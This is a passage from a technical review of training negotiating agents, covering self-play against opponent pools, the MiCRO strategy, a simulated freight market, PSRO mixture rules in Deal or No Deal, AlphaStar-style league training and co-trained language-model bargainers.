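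### A pool against self-play

*Training a Negotiating Agent through Self-Play* (Jurševskis, 2022), a Delft bachelor's thesis that Renting co-supervised, compared training against a pool of opponents with self-play. In this self-play, the agent trained against a second learner of the same design with a separate policy, whereas the self-play with language models described earlier used a single policy for both sides. Jurševskis tested every version against ten agents written by students on a Delft course and repeated each test ten times.

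| Training partners | Agent's average score | Opponents' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pool of existing agents | 0.671 | 0.764 |
| One self-play partner | 0.704 | 0.242 |
| Two self-play partners | 0.743 | 0.425 |
| Five self-play partners | 0.691 | 0.273 |
| Half pool, half self-play | 0.734 | 0.445 |

Self-play seems to give the agent a slightly higher score than the pool does, but the gap of 0.033 is smaller than the variation between repetitions. The opponents' scores differ far more. The pool-trained agent reached agreement 98.8 per cent of the time and left its partners with more than it took. Jurševskis describes the agent with one self-play partner as behaving like a hardliner, and it reached agreement only 81.2 per cent of the time.

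Failed negotiations scored 0, so the pool-trained agent averaged about 0.68 per deal and the hardliner 0.87. At those scores, the hardliner has the higher overall average only if it reaches a deal in more than about 77 per cent of its negotiations. Its deal rate against these ten students' agents was four percentage points above that threshold, and a few more stubborn partners would have reversed the ranking. Agents from the same course also appeared in training, so the results may not hold for partners written elsewhere.

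Adding a second self-play partner, or mixing self-play with the pool, raised both the agent's score and its partners' scores. This is modest evidence that varied partners make a hardline agent more willing to concede without lowering its own score. Adding more partners did not keep helping, and with five the score fell back. Jurševskis suggests this happened because the setup updated the partners' policies more often as their number grew.

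### MiCRO, a rule that keeps pace with its partner

In the same paper, de Jonge presented MiCRO ("minimal concession in reply to new offers"), a strategy so simple that its success raised doubts about the competition's scenarios. Before the negotiation, the agent lists every possible deal from best to worst for itself. At each turn it counts how many different offers it has made and how many it has received. If it has made no more than it has received, it proposes the next deal on its list. Otherwise it repeats one of its old offers at random. It never proposes a deal worse than no agreement, and it accepts any offer at least as good as the worst one it is currently willing to make.

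In the ten-unit game, two MiCRO agents would both ask for 10, then both ask for 9, and so on until one asked for 5 and the other accepted. Against a partner that keeps repeating a demand for 7, MiCRO would ask for 10, drop to 9 in reply to the single new offer, and stay there until the deadline. The bluffer that ruined the flexible policy in the first example would gain nothing by refusing. But MiCRO would deadlock with every partner that really would not move, so it has the same drawback as the fixed demand of 7.

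MiCRO counts any new offer from its opponent as a concession, even one that is worse for MiCRO than the last. It does not estimate the opponent's preferences, so it cannot judge how much the opponent gave up by making an offer. Counting new offers still gives MiCRO some protection, because the opponent likes only a limited number of deals and each new offer uses one up.

De Jonge matched MiCRO against the leading agents from four years of the competition, many of which built statistical models of their opponents. Against the top three from 2018, MiCRO averaged 0.667, while the best of them averaged 0.654. Against the top three from 2013, it averaged 0.68, and the runner-up averaged 0.65. It tied for first in the 2019 group. In all four groups, MiCRO was also the best response to itself, meaning that no other agent in the group scored higher against it.

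The explanation lies in the scenarios. When two agents work down their lists at the same pace, there is a point at which they first have an acceptable deal in common. In 29 of the 35 scenarios from 2012 and 2013, the scores at that point were within 0.1 of the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains and a common standard for a balanced agreement. The scenarios were so nearly symmetrical that counting offers led to a good deal. A high score in them is therefore poor evidence that an agent can read its partner, and an agent trained in them may have little need to learn how. (De Jonge still regards modelling the opponent as essential in harder scenarios, and intended MiCRO as a yardstick, not for practical use.)

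MiCRO's competition results support Renting's point about the make-up of the group. Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, report that it finished ninth of 19 in 2022 and second of 15 in 2023. They also extended the rule to three or more parties and found that whether it can be exploited depends on how this is done. An agent that matches the party that has conceded most will keep conceding even while a third party makes no further concessions. They therefore chose to match the party that has conceded least.

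### Nine agents in a freight market

All these experiments involve two or three agents and end when the agents agree or run out of time. In a real market, a partner that has agreed a price may still drop the deal for a better one. De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, added this kind of competition in a simulated freight market. They work for a company that develops freight-negotiation software, and the simulation uses artificially generated prices.

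The pool had nine kinds of agent, each in two versions, one for shippers with goods to move and one for carriers with trucks. Two followed simple rules, one searched over possible offers, two calculated the offer with the highest expected value, two imitated another agent's offers, and two learned by reinforcement. Every shipper bargained with every carrier at the same time, and each side had six turns.

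The Gale–Shapley procedure then matched shippers with carriers. Each shipper applied to the carrier that had agreed to the lowest price. Each carrier provisionally kept its best-paying applicant and rejected the others, who then applied to their next cheapest carrier. This continued until no rejected shipper had a carrier left to apply to. A carrier could therefore agree on prices with several shippers and still get no work.

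The researchers ran 400 rounds with nine carriers and nine shippers. They also ran 432 rounds with two carriers missing and 432 with two shippers missing, covering all 36 possible pairs in each case.

Both reinforcement-learning agents used the same algorithm and the same amount of training. The first, RL, trained in isolated negotiations against one opponent at a time, drawn from five of the hand-written agents. Its reward rose as the price improved and was zero if there was no deal. The second, RL2, trained alongside one or two rivals on its own side, all competing for a single counterpart. It earned a similar reward for price, but only if it won the match. It lost 0.15 if it agreed a price but the counterpart went to a rival, and 0.5 if it reached no agreement.

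| Carrier agent | Match rate, balanced | Match rate, carriers scarce | Match rate, shippers scarce | Average margin, balanced | Average margin, shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL (trained in isolation) | 62% | 84% | 16% | $90.40 | $40.80 |
| Search | 69% | 82% | 23% | $71.40 | $30.60 |
| RL2 (trained among rivals) | 92% | 93% | 92% | $28.70 | $36.40 |
| Simplest rule | 93% | 93% | 94% | −$45.80 | −$62.10 |

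(The margin is the price minus a reference price for the route, and counts as zero when the carrier has no match.)

RL's match rate fell from 62 to 16 per cent when nine carriers had to compete for seven shippers. Some drop was unavoidable, since at most 78 per cent of carriers could find work, but most of the other agents lost far less. RL had never trained against a rival offering the same shipper a lower price. In its training, a high price always succeeded if the partner accepted it. The search agent, which had no training, also took no account of rivals, and its match rate collapsed in much the same way. Unfamiliar partners are unlikely to explain RL's drop, because all five of its training opponents were in the tournament.

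The simplest rule kept its match rate as steady as RL2's by accepting prices below the reference, so RL2's steadiness may not come from its training among rivals. An agent can nearly always find work if its price is low enough. In a smaller side experiment, two untrained language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters found work as carriers every time but averaged margins of −$136 and −$113.

RL's collapse also reduced its earnings less than the match rates suggest. When shippers were scarce, it still earned about as much on average as RL2, from roughly a sixth as many matches. The percentages that de Avila-Armenta and colleagues report imply that RL's matched deals averaged about 20 per cent above the reference price, although no carrier could ask for more than 7.5 per cent above it. Some shippers must therefore have offered more than any carrier could ask for. The most likely explanation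 is that RL2 made these offers when acting as a shipper.

### Why RL2's losses cannot settle the question

As a shipper, RL2 found a carrier 81 to 84 per cent of the time but paid too much. In the balanced market it averaged $788 in profit, while the other eight averaged between $1,039 and $1,125. Its shortfall against each of the eight was statistically significant, both in this market and when shippers were scarce. In one round the researchers traced, it opened at about 94 per cent of the most it could afford, and whichever carrier it faced accepted at once.

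This result is not direct proof that training among rivals teaches an agent to give too much away, because the researchers found a flaw in how one of RL2's inputs was handled. The input was meant to give the share of RL2's other negotiations that had already closed or had a satisfactory offer on the table. In training, RL2 had only one negotiation at a time, so the input stayed at a neutral default. In the tournament it had up to nine at once, and the true value would have varied. To avoid giving the policy values that had not occurred in training, the software reset the input to the default before every decision. RL2 therefore bargained with each carrier as though it had no information about the others, and could not use a good offer from one as a reason to hold out with another.

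De Avila-Armenta and colleagues blame this mismatch for the poor payoffs. They rule out the reward as the cause because it included the price. But RL2's reward also differed from RL's in its penalty for failure. As with the contract sellers described earlier, such a penalty pushes an agent towards conceding. In the same choice between a certain 0.5 and a possible 0.8, a penalty of 0.5 means that holding out is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 77 per cent of the time.

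The balance of supply and demand in training may also have mattered. RL2 always competed with at least one rival for a single counterpart, so it learned under constant scarcity, where a generous opening offer makes sense. Its results fit this explanation, since it came fifth of nine among the shippers when carriers were scarce, and no shipper's profit differed significantly from any other's. Separating these causes would take at least two new versions of RL2, one that could see its other negotiations during training, which the researchers plan to build, and one that trained with varying numbers of rivals and counterparts.

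## Populations built from repeated best responses in Deal or No Deal

A hand-written pool contains only the habits that its designers thought to include. If nobody writes a soft partner that pretends to be tough, the agent never trains against one. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed producing the partners by training as well. Their method, Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), starts with a single policy, usually one that moves at random, and then repeats four steps:

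1. Play every policy in the population against every other many times, and enter the average payoffs in a table.
2. Apply a mixture rule, which uses the table to give each policy a probability.
3. Train a new policy to earn as much as possible against partners drawn with those probabilities. The partners stay frozen during this step.
4. Add the new policy to the population.

In the ten-unit game, suppose the population contains the flexible bargainer that opens at 7 and drops to 3 after a refusal. The best response is to refuse once, so training against this bargainer would produce a bluffer without anyone designing one. Later agents could then train against the bluffer. But this happens only if the mixture rule gives the flexible bargainer enough weight.

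### How the mixture rule changes the next demand

A simpler version of the game shows how much the rule matters. Both parties state their demands at the same time. If the demands total ten units or less, each party gets what it asked for and any remaining units are wasted. Otherwise both get nothing. The population has three policies, which demand 3, 4 and 7 units. The one that demands 7 is the newest. The table gives the units each policy earns.

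| Policy | Against 3 | Against 4 | Against 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Demand 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Demand 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The next policy can learn any whole-number demand. Which one it learns depends on the partners it meets.

| Mixture rule | Training partners | Best response | Average earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest policy only | Always 7 | Demand 3 | 3 |
| Equal weights | 3, 4 and 7 equally often | Demand 6 | 4 |
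| Nash equilibrium (first) | Always 4 | Demand 6 | 6 |
| Nash equilibrium (second) | 3 with probability 3/7, 7 with probability 4/7 | Demand 3 or 7 | 3 |
| Nash bargaining product | 3 and 7 equally often | Demand 7 | 3.5 |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can earn more by changing only its own policy. Here the rule computes equilibria over only the three policies in the table, and there is more than one. If it selects the first, the next agent learns to demand 6. If it selects the second, the process stops, because no new demand would earn more than 3. About a third of the time, two agents drawn from that second mixture would both demand 7 and deadlock. Researchers usually judge PSRO by how much a player could still gain by deviating, which is zero for this population even though it bargains badly.

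In a two-player game such as poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, so it matters less which one training finds. Bargaining games do not guarantee this. Lanctot and colleagues warned that in such games, best responses to an equilibrium can overfit to it. They therefore gave every policy in the population at least a small probability, so that each new agent also trains with partners that the equilibrium leaves out.

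There is some evidence that training with a population helps agents play with unfamiliar partners. In a laser-tag game on three small maps, agents that had learned alongside each other lost 34, 63 and 72 per cent of their reward when paired with agents from other runs. A parallel version of PSRO cut these losses to 6, 8 and 15 per cent. In an apple-gathering game, where players hardly needed to coordinate, agents that had learned alongside each other lost almost no reward with new partners. The partners in these tests came from the same training procedure, so the results are evidence about handling arbitrary conventions that differ between runs, but little evidence about playing with agents that somebody else has built.

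### The Nash product

Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, brought PSRO to negotiation. One of their additions was a family of mixture rules based on the Nash bargaining product,

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the two sides' average payoffs and d₁ and d₂ are what they get without a deal. The product favours outcomes that are both efficient and balanced. A 9–1 split and a 5–5 split both use all ten units, but their products are 9 and 25. To find the best mixture, the software maximises the sum of the logarithms of the two gains, which has the same solution and is easier to climb in small steps.

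The last row of the table above shows that a mixture chosen for its balance can train a hard bargainer. With only the three policies available, the highest product comes from tossing a coin to decide which side demands 7 while the other demands 3, so each side averages 5. But the agent in training meets its partners one at a time and does not observe the toss. It faces a demand of 3 half the time and 7 half the time, and its best response is to demand 7.

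Li and colleagues tested the rule in Colored Trails, a game in which players use coloured chips to move towards a flag on a board. Two players each offer a trade to a third, who can accept one offer or neither. The researchers measured how far the results fell short of the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Rules based on the Nash product took five of the top six places on boards held out of training. The agents had trained together, so the result shows only that they traded efficiently with familiar partners on new boards.

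### Identifying the partner during play

The main experiments used Deal or No Deal, the item-splitting game in which Lewis and colleagues had trained their agents. This version has five to seven items, and each player's private values for them add up to 10 points. The players take turns proposing a split, for up to ten turns in total, and send no text. The game is still far too large to solve exactly, with an estimated 13 trillion situations that the first player could tell apart.

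Before each move, a population-trained agent simulates 300 continuations of the negotiation. For each one, a neural network trained on earlier games generates values that the partner might have, given the offers so far. The agent then draws one of the population's policies to play the partner, favouring those that would have been likely to make the partner's past moves. This policy is used to simulate the partner's replies, and a second network estimates how the negotiation will end. The agent then makes the move it tried most often in the simulations.

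An agent facing a mixture of partner policies can use Bayes' rule to infer which one its partner is using. Suppose half the policies are soft and refuse an opening demand of 7 only one time in ten, while the other half are tough and always refuse it. After one refusal, the probability that the partner is tough rises from 50 to 91 per cent, and the agent has good reason to concede. Suppose instead that the mixture is one-third soft, one-third tough and one-third bluffers that always refuse once. After one refusal, the partner is equally likely to be tough or a bluffer, at about 48 per cent each, and the agent may do better to hold out a little longer.

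The population supplies the training partners and limits the beliefs the agent can form about an unfamiliar opponent. For example, an agent whose population has no bluffers will treat every bluff as real toughness.

Search made the responses stronger. Against an opponent trained by self-play with its own learning partner, a standard reinforcement learner without search scored lower, even after 20,000 games, than the agents that used search.

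### Five agents and 129 people

Li and colleagues trained more than 100 population-based agents. They varied the mixture rule, what the search tried to maximise, and how the finished agent chose its moves. They then played 113 agents against one another and used the results to select five for a study with people:

- **Self-play**, a reinforcement learner with no population and no search
- **Comp1** and **Comp2**, the most competitive of the population-trained agents
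- **Coop**, the most cooperative
- **Fair**, the one whose payoffs were closest to its partners'

Participants earned 10 cents a point. In one group, 129 people each played one game with every agent, which left 547 games after exclusions. In the other group, 217 people played 483 games with each other and averaged 6.93 points (95 per cent interval 6.72 to 7.14).

| Agent | Agent's average | People's average | Average of both sides |
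|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 6.50 (5.93–7.06) | 5.86 (5.37–6.40) | 6.18 (5.82–6.56) |
| Comp1 | 5.49 (4.87–6.11) | 5.14 (4.56–5.63) | 5.30 (4.93–5.76) |
| Comp2 | 5.54 (4.96–6.10) | 6.00 (5.49–6.55) | 5.76 (5.33–6.12) |
| Coop | 6.17 (5.66–6.64) | 6.71 (6.23–7.20) | 6.44 (6.11–6.75) |
| Fair | 5.98 (5.44–6.49) | 7.39 (6.89–7.87) | 6.69 (6.34–7.01) |

(The ranges are 95 per cent intervals.)

The agents differed most clearly in how many points they left for people. Fair left them 1.5 points more than the self-play agent did, and the two intervals are well apart. The agents' own scores are closer together and their intervals all overlap, so the self-play agent's half-point lead over Fair is uncertain. Fair was the only agent whose joint result with people came close to what two people achieved together. Li and colleagues had chosen Fair for equal payoffs with other agents, but it gave people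 1.4 points more than it kept.

People reached a deal with agents in 96.2 per cent of games and with each other in 99.8 per cent. These rates exclude games that hit the two-minute time limit, which were 15.2 per cent of games with agents and 6.3 per cent of games between people. Counting every timeout as a failure would lower the deal rates to roughly 82 and 94 per cent. Many timeouts were probably not deadlocks, because the software made the agents wait about ten seconds before each move. But long standoffs are more likely than quick agreements to run out of time, so the published rates probably overstate how often bargaining succeeded.

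The self-play agent averaged 6.50 with people and 4.85 with a copy of itself. In contrast, Lewis and colleagues had found that their trained agent did far better with its frozen training partner than with people. A low self-play score may just mean that two hard bargainers met, and it doesn't predict how people will respond to either of them.

### Whether Fair concedes too much

The games among the five agents better show how Fair handles tough partners. Fair earned 6.52 with its own copy. With the self-play agent it earned 5.47, more than the self-play agent earned against its own copy, so Fair did better by conceding to that partner. With Comp2 it earned only 4.19, while Comp2 earned 6.86. Comp2 earned 5.04 against its own copy, so a firmer policy could have earned at least 0.85 points more than Fair did with the same partner. Fair's regret was therefore small with the self-play agent and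 substantial with Comp2.

A partner can also gain by being tough with Fair. Replacing one copy of Fair with the self-play agent raises that side's earnings from 6.52 to 6.96 and lowers the remaining Fair agent's earnings by more than a point. This gain of 0.44 is a minimum estimate of Fair's exploitability, because none of the five agents had trained specifically against it, and one that had might gain much more. The human study could not reveal this weakness either, since each person met Fair only once and could not learn what it gives in to.

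### How much credit the population deserves

Li and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why Fair got on with people. One is that it learned from a varied population, because its mixture rule put weight on many policies and so let it consider many kinds of partner. The other is that its search maximised the Nash product instead of its own payoff. This second explanation doesn't depend on the training population, since an agent that values its partner's points will leave more for its partner whatever it trained against.

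The comparisons among the agents favour the second explanation. Comp1 and Fair used the same mixture rule, yet people earned 5.14 with Comp1 and 7.39 with Fair. The rule was the correlated equilibrium that spread probability most evenly. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends a policy to each side, and neither gains by disobeying. Comp1's search penalised unequal payoffs, whereas Fair's maximised the Nash product. The two agents also chose their final moves differently, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search.

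Comparing Coop with Fair is the closest thing to a test of the mixture rule, because both agents searched for a high Nash product and chose their final moves in the same way. Coop's training gave all the policies equal weight, while Fair's used the correlated equilibrium. Their joint averages with people were 6.44 and 6.69, a gap well within the uncertainty. The comparison gives little evidence that the choice of rule mattered much here, though it covers only one agent of each kind.

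Comp2 and the self-play agent both tried to maximise their own points. Comp2 trained against a population and used search, but it averaged 5.54 with people, compared with 6.50 for the self-play agent. This suggests that training against a population is not enough to produce good bargaining with strangers.

*Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), describes experiments in which Wang and Wellman varied the mixture rule and the response objective together. Here too, the objective was pivotal in steering the population towards goals such as higher joint payoffs, and a well-chosen mixture rule could then improve the results further.

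These results don't show that populations are useless for bargaining, because the study was a poor test of opponent diversity. It selected agents for their contrasting styles, which was sensible for learning how people respond to each style. A proper test would keep the objective, the search and the method of choosing moves the same, and vary only the training partners. It would also need several training runs with each type of partner, because one unusually generous agent could otherwise decide the result.

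### Threats that nobody would carry out

In Deal or No Deal, both sides get 0 if they fail to agree. *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025) gives each player a private outside offer, a bundle of items to fall back on if there is no deal. Players can truthfully tell each other whether their bundle is worth more or less than 5 points. Either player can walk away at any time, and every round of delay reduces payoffs by 1 per cent.

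Outside offers make empty threats possible. Suppose a player with an outside offer worth 3 threatens to walk away unless it gets 7. If the partner believes the threat and gives in, neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, so the result is a Nash equilibrium. But if the partner insisted on a 5–5 split, the player would do better to accept 5 than to leave with 3. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring each plan to remain the best choice at later points in the game, including points the players never expect to reach.

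Ordinary PSRO cannot apply this test, because its payoff table records only how whole policies do against each other. The tree-exploiting version keeps a simplified tree of the negotiation and works backwards through it to find a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Adding each new policy at every decision point would make the tree unmanageably large, so the software adds it at only a few points, M for each player, favouring those where the expected gain is largest.

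Konicki and colleagues compared subgame-perfect and ordinary Nash equilibria as targets for the next best response. When M was 4 or 8, the settings that worked best, the remaining gains from deviating generally shrank faster with subgame-perfect targets. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons at those settings, with p-values between 0.006 and 0.021. Results at other settings were less consistent. Konicki and colleagues suggest that equilibria built on empty threats may be especially easy to exploit, and so make poor training targets, but they did not test this directly.

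The approach could leave an agent badly prepared for people. A partner that always acts in its own interest will accept a small share if the alternative is worse, so an agent trained only with such partners has no reason to learn that a low offer can lead to a walkout. People who negotiated with Lewis and colleagues' agents often did walk away with nothing. A useful training population may need some partners that carry out threats even when this leaves them worse off, provided the agent doesn't learn to treat every threat as credible. The tree-exploiting agents never played against people or separately trained partners, so it is unclear how they would handle either.

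### Language models as bargainers and as designers

With language models, a new policy can simply be a new instruction. In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) used PSRO to choose the tone of messages in a fruit-trading game. They began with four instructions: be calm, be assertive, be submissive, or use any tone. In each round, they sampled new instructions at random, tried them against the current mixture of instructions, and kept the one that scored highest.

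At first the mixture gave the most weight to "submissive". PSRO first added "angry", then "relaxed" and "enthusiastic". The first step resembles the ten-unit game, where a pool of soft partners rewards a tough demand. But the model's weights never changed, and another language model worked out the payoffs from the messages. Gemp and colleagues also measured how much a model gained by following game-theoretic advice, but they did so for a different algorithm, which chose from a fixed list of instructions. Their experiments therefore don't show how much the tones PSRO discovered would help against a new partner.

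More recent work uses language models to design parts of PSRO itself. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), a model repeatedly rewrote the code for the mixture rule, and versions that reduced exploitability were kept. The resulting rule was among the top three on all 18 games tested, which included poker and dice games. Four of these had been used in the search. A simpler rule distilled from it did slightly better on games outside the search, which suggests that the model had added details that suited only the search games. The paper leaves cooperative games with partly shared interests, the kind closest to bargaining, for future work.

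Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, had a language model write each new policy as a readable program. They tested the resulting programs in 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 hand-written programs not used in training. The version with the most powerful search for best responses lost by an average of 25 points to the opponent it did worst against, compared with 38 for a simpler version, though the uncertainty on these figures is large. But the simpler version won by more on average across all 43 opponents, by 160 points compared with 51.

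Hennes and colleagues attribute this to the mixture rule. As weak policies drop out of the equilibrium, new policies get less reward for exploiting them. A bargaining population could lose the partners that concede easily in the same way, and its later agents would then have little reason to learn when they can safely ask for more.

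## League training and counterparts that learn at the same time

PSRO trains one new policy at a time while the rest of the population stays frozen. League training trains several agents at once and regularly saves copies of them, so each agent plays against both current and earlier opponents. DeepMind built the best-known league for StarCraft II, a war game in which one player's win is the other's loss. Researchers have since used parts of its design to train negotiating agents, but in negotiation, training against the toughest opponents can teach an agent the wrong behavior.

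### AlphaStar's league

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that league training produced AlphaStar, a program that ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players in 2019. They built the league because an agent that plays only against itself can forget how to beat its earlier versions. DeepMind's shorter account of the project, *AlphaStar* (2019), illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that favours rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and never improves.

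An older remedy, fictitious self-play, trains the agent against all its past versions equally often. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture of policies converges to a Nash equilibrium. But many of the games go to waste on opponents that the agent already beats almost every time. AlphaStar's league therefore samples past versions by difficulty. If x is the probability that the agent beats an opponent, that opponent gets a weight of

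(1 − x)^p

where a higher p concentrates training on the hardest opponents. An agent that is struggling uses the weight x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of about its own strength. With three opponents and p = 2, the two rules give very different training mixtures.

| Agent's chance of winning | Share of games, (1 − x)² | Share of games, x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 23% | 58% |
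| 10% | 76% | 21% |

The league has three kinds of agent. The main agents are the ones the designers want to keep. They play 35 per cent of their games in self-play against the latest main agents, 50 per cent against past versions of every agent in the league, and 15 per cent against past exploiters and against old main agents that they can no longer beat. Main exploiters play only against main agents, to find their weaknesses. League exploiters play against past versions of every agent, to find strategies that no agent in the league can handle.

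When a main exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or runs out of time, the software saves a copy and resets the exploiter to its starting policy, which imitates human players. The exploiter can therefore be a narrow specialist. DeepMind compares it to a friend who helps a player train by exposing the player's flaws, without trying to learn to beat everyone.

In a smaller version of the experiment, main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Pure self-play reached a similar rating to the main agents alone, 1,519, but a self-play agent won only 46 per cent of games against the past version it did worst against, compared with about 70 per cent for agents that kept playing old versions.

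AlphaStar's ranking does not show that it was hard to exploit, because it played under anonymous accounts and people could not study it and come back with a plan. Vinyals and colleagues note that the matches did not directly measure exploitation under repeated play. Ding's Princeton doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), tested for such exploitation in Street Fighter II. League training produced the highest-rated agent on the left side of the screen and came a close second to PSRO on the right, after nearly four times as much training. Yet a new exploiter, trained against the frozen league agents, learned to win 94 per cent of fights. People also beat the trained agents fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

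Exploiters also take a lot of computation to train. *TStarBot-X* (2020), an attempt to reproduce AlphaStar's league with less computing power, reports that one training period for the exploiters took more than ten days at AlphaStar's settings. When the researchers shortened it, the exploiters could hardly keep up with the main agent and fell further behind as training went on.

### When the toughest opponent cannot be beaten

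A StarCraft agent that keeps losing to an exploiter can look for a counter-strategy that wins, but a bargaining agent has no such option against a frozen partner, a saved copy that never changes its demand. If that partner insists on 7 units in the ten-unit game, the agent can only accept 3 or get nothing, so more practice against it can only teach the agent to concede. A hardliner that was still learning might eventually lower its demand.

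AlphaStar's sampling rule would make the agent meet these partners more often. Bargaining has no winner, so each partner can be weighted by the share of the ten units that the agent does not earn. Suppose 30 per cent of the saved partners are tough and the rest are soft. An agent that always demands 7 earns 7 from soft partners and nothing from tough ones, so their weights are 0.3 and 1. Tough partners then make up 59 per cent of its training negotiations, just above the 57 per cent at which always demanding 3 starts to earn more than always demanding 7.

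So the agent switches to demanding 3. It now earns 3 from every partner, so all the weights are equal and the share of tough partners falls back to 30 per cent. Demanding 7 is then better again, so the rule creates a cycle here even though it was meant to prevent them. If training stops while the agent is demanding 3, it will leave every soft partner 4 units more than necessary.

Vinyals and colleagues explain that the rule pushes an agent to improve its worst result instead of its average. In StarCraft, this makes the agent hard to beat. In the ten-unit game, the policy that always asks for 3 has the best worst-case result of the three policies compared at the start.

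*Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) studied the same weakness in agents that maximise their own payoff and assume their actions don't affect the opponent. One test game was Chicken, in which each player gets 3 if both give way and 1 if neither does. If only one gives way, it gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5. Slides on the work from AT&T Labs-Research give results for Bully, a strategy that commits to holding out. Bully averaged 3.4 against two learning algorithms, which mostly gave way, as best-response training rewards them for doing. It did badly against itself. The slides summarise the tactic as "Feign stupidity!", because a player that seems unable to learn forces the other to adapt.

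A league of bargainers would be full of saved copies that cannot learn. Its exploiters would also be unreliable training opponents. Against an agent that always gives way after one refusal, an exploiter learns to refuse once. It gets no practice with an agent that stands firm, so its behavior after a second refusal depends partly on whatever policy it started with. The main agent can learn to call the bluff if the saved exploiter happens to back down, but it learns that giving way was right if the exploiter keeps refusing.

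Some training methods reward the adversary for lowering the agent's score. In StarCraft this is the same as winning, but in other games the adversary can do it by ruining the outcome for both sides. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, two earlier methods produced agents that blocked the plate dispenser so that their partner could not finish any dishes. The partner learns nothing because no policy would have done better.

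Their remedy is to require that the adversary's policy be a best response to at least one possible partner. In Overcooked, an adversary trained under this rule found a real flaw in an agent trained by self-play, which relied on both cooks circling the kitchen clockwise. When the adversary went the other way, an equally sensible choice, their joint score fell from 240 to 4.6.

The rule would filter out much less in bargaining. Demanding 7 is a best response to a partner that will accept 3, so a hardliner passes. Strictly speaking, so does a partner that refuses everything, since it loses nothing by refusing when the other side offers nothing. Lauffer and colleagues also tested a variant that looks more promising. It rewards the adversary for causing regret, so the adversary gains only if some other agent could have done better with it. A partner that refuses everything causes no regret. A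 hardliner causes regret of 3 in an agent that deadlocks with it and none in an agent that accepts 3. A soft partner causes regret of 4 in an agent that asks it for only 3, which would counteract the tendency to capitulate. Lauffer and colleagues tested these methods mainly on cooperative tasks, not on bargaining.

### Two learners in one conversation

A much simpler arrangement has just two agents, both of which learn. When Bergemann and colleagues trained their own bargaining model, they instead used a frozen GPT-4.1 as the opponent, partly to avoid the "degenerate equilibria" that agents can settle into when they adapt to each other.

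The worry has some support from self-play, where one model takes both roles. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Impasse*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a trading game won by the player who ends with the more valuable goods. The training reward rose, but the model's win rate against a fixed version of Google's Gemini fell. Its games against itself had begun to end the same way every time, which stopped the learning, as also happens when every attempt in a group ends in deadlock.

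They restored the signal by detecting this uniformity, then scoring the usual result lower and rare ones higher. The average win rate against three outside models was 32 per cent, up from 21 per cent for the best earlier method. The fix might backfire in ordinary bargaining. If the software sorted results into deals and failures, it would start discouraging deals once they became reliable.

In *IB-RL* (isolated bilateral reinforcement learning), Wang, Cai and colleagues at ByteDance (2026) trained two separate models together. The models take part in the same conversation, but each has its own reward and updates. GRPO compares an agent's attempts only with other attempts in which that agent's current version took part, and each model learns only from the words it produced.

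Each model also keeps a store of its own past versions for the other to practise against. The software draws one of three arrangements for each round of training:

- With probability 0.7, the two current models train against each other.
- With probability 0.2, the first model trains against a past version of the second, while the second trains against the current first.
- With probability 0.1, the second model trains against a past version of the first, while the first trains against the current second.

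The first model faces its partner's current version 80 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent, whereas AlphaStar's main agents played most of their games against older versions. Like AlphaStar's league, IB-RL includes past versions in training, but it has no exploiters to search for weaknesses.

In a telesales task, the customer model updates half as often as the sales model and with a tenth of the learning rate. When both models change quickly, it is unclear whether an agent's reward rose because the agent improved or because its partner changed. Slowing one model down keeps it nearly fixed for a while as the other learns.

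Ding cites a proof that two independent learners reach a Nash equilibrium if one takes much smaller steps than the other. The proof covers two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but in Ding's tests on one such game, Street Fighter, unequal learning speeds did no better than equal ones. In bargaining, the choice of who learns slowly may also affect the split. A slow learner appears committed to its position, so the faster learner has more reason to adapt, as the learners did to Bully. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a deliberate version of this asymmetry, in which one language model updates only after it has seen its opponent update several times.

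### Agreement with strangers in Deal or No Deal

Wang, Cai and colleagues wanted to reduce the static-counterpart mismatch, their term for the average reward an agent earns with the frozen partner it trained against minus the average it earns with new partners. They show that this difference equals a covariance, which is positive when the conversations that earned the most reward in training are less likely to happen with new partners.

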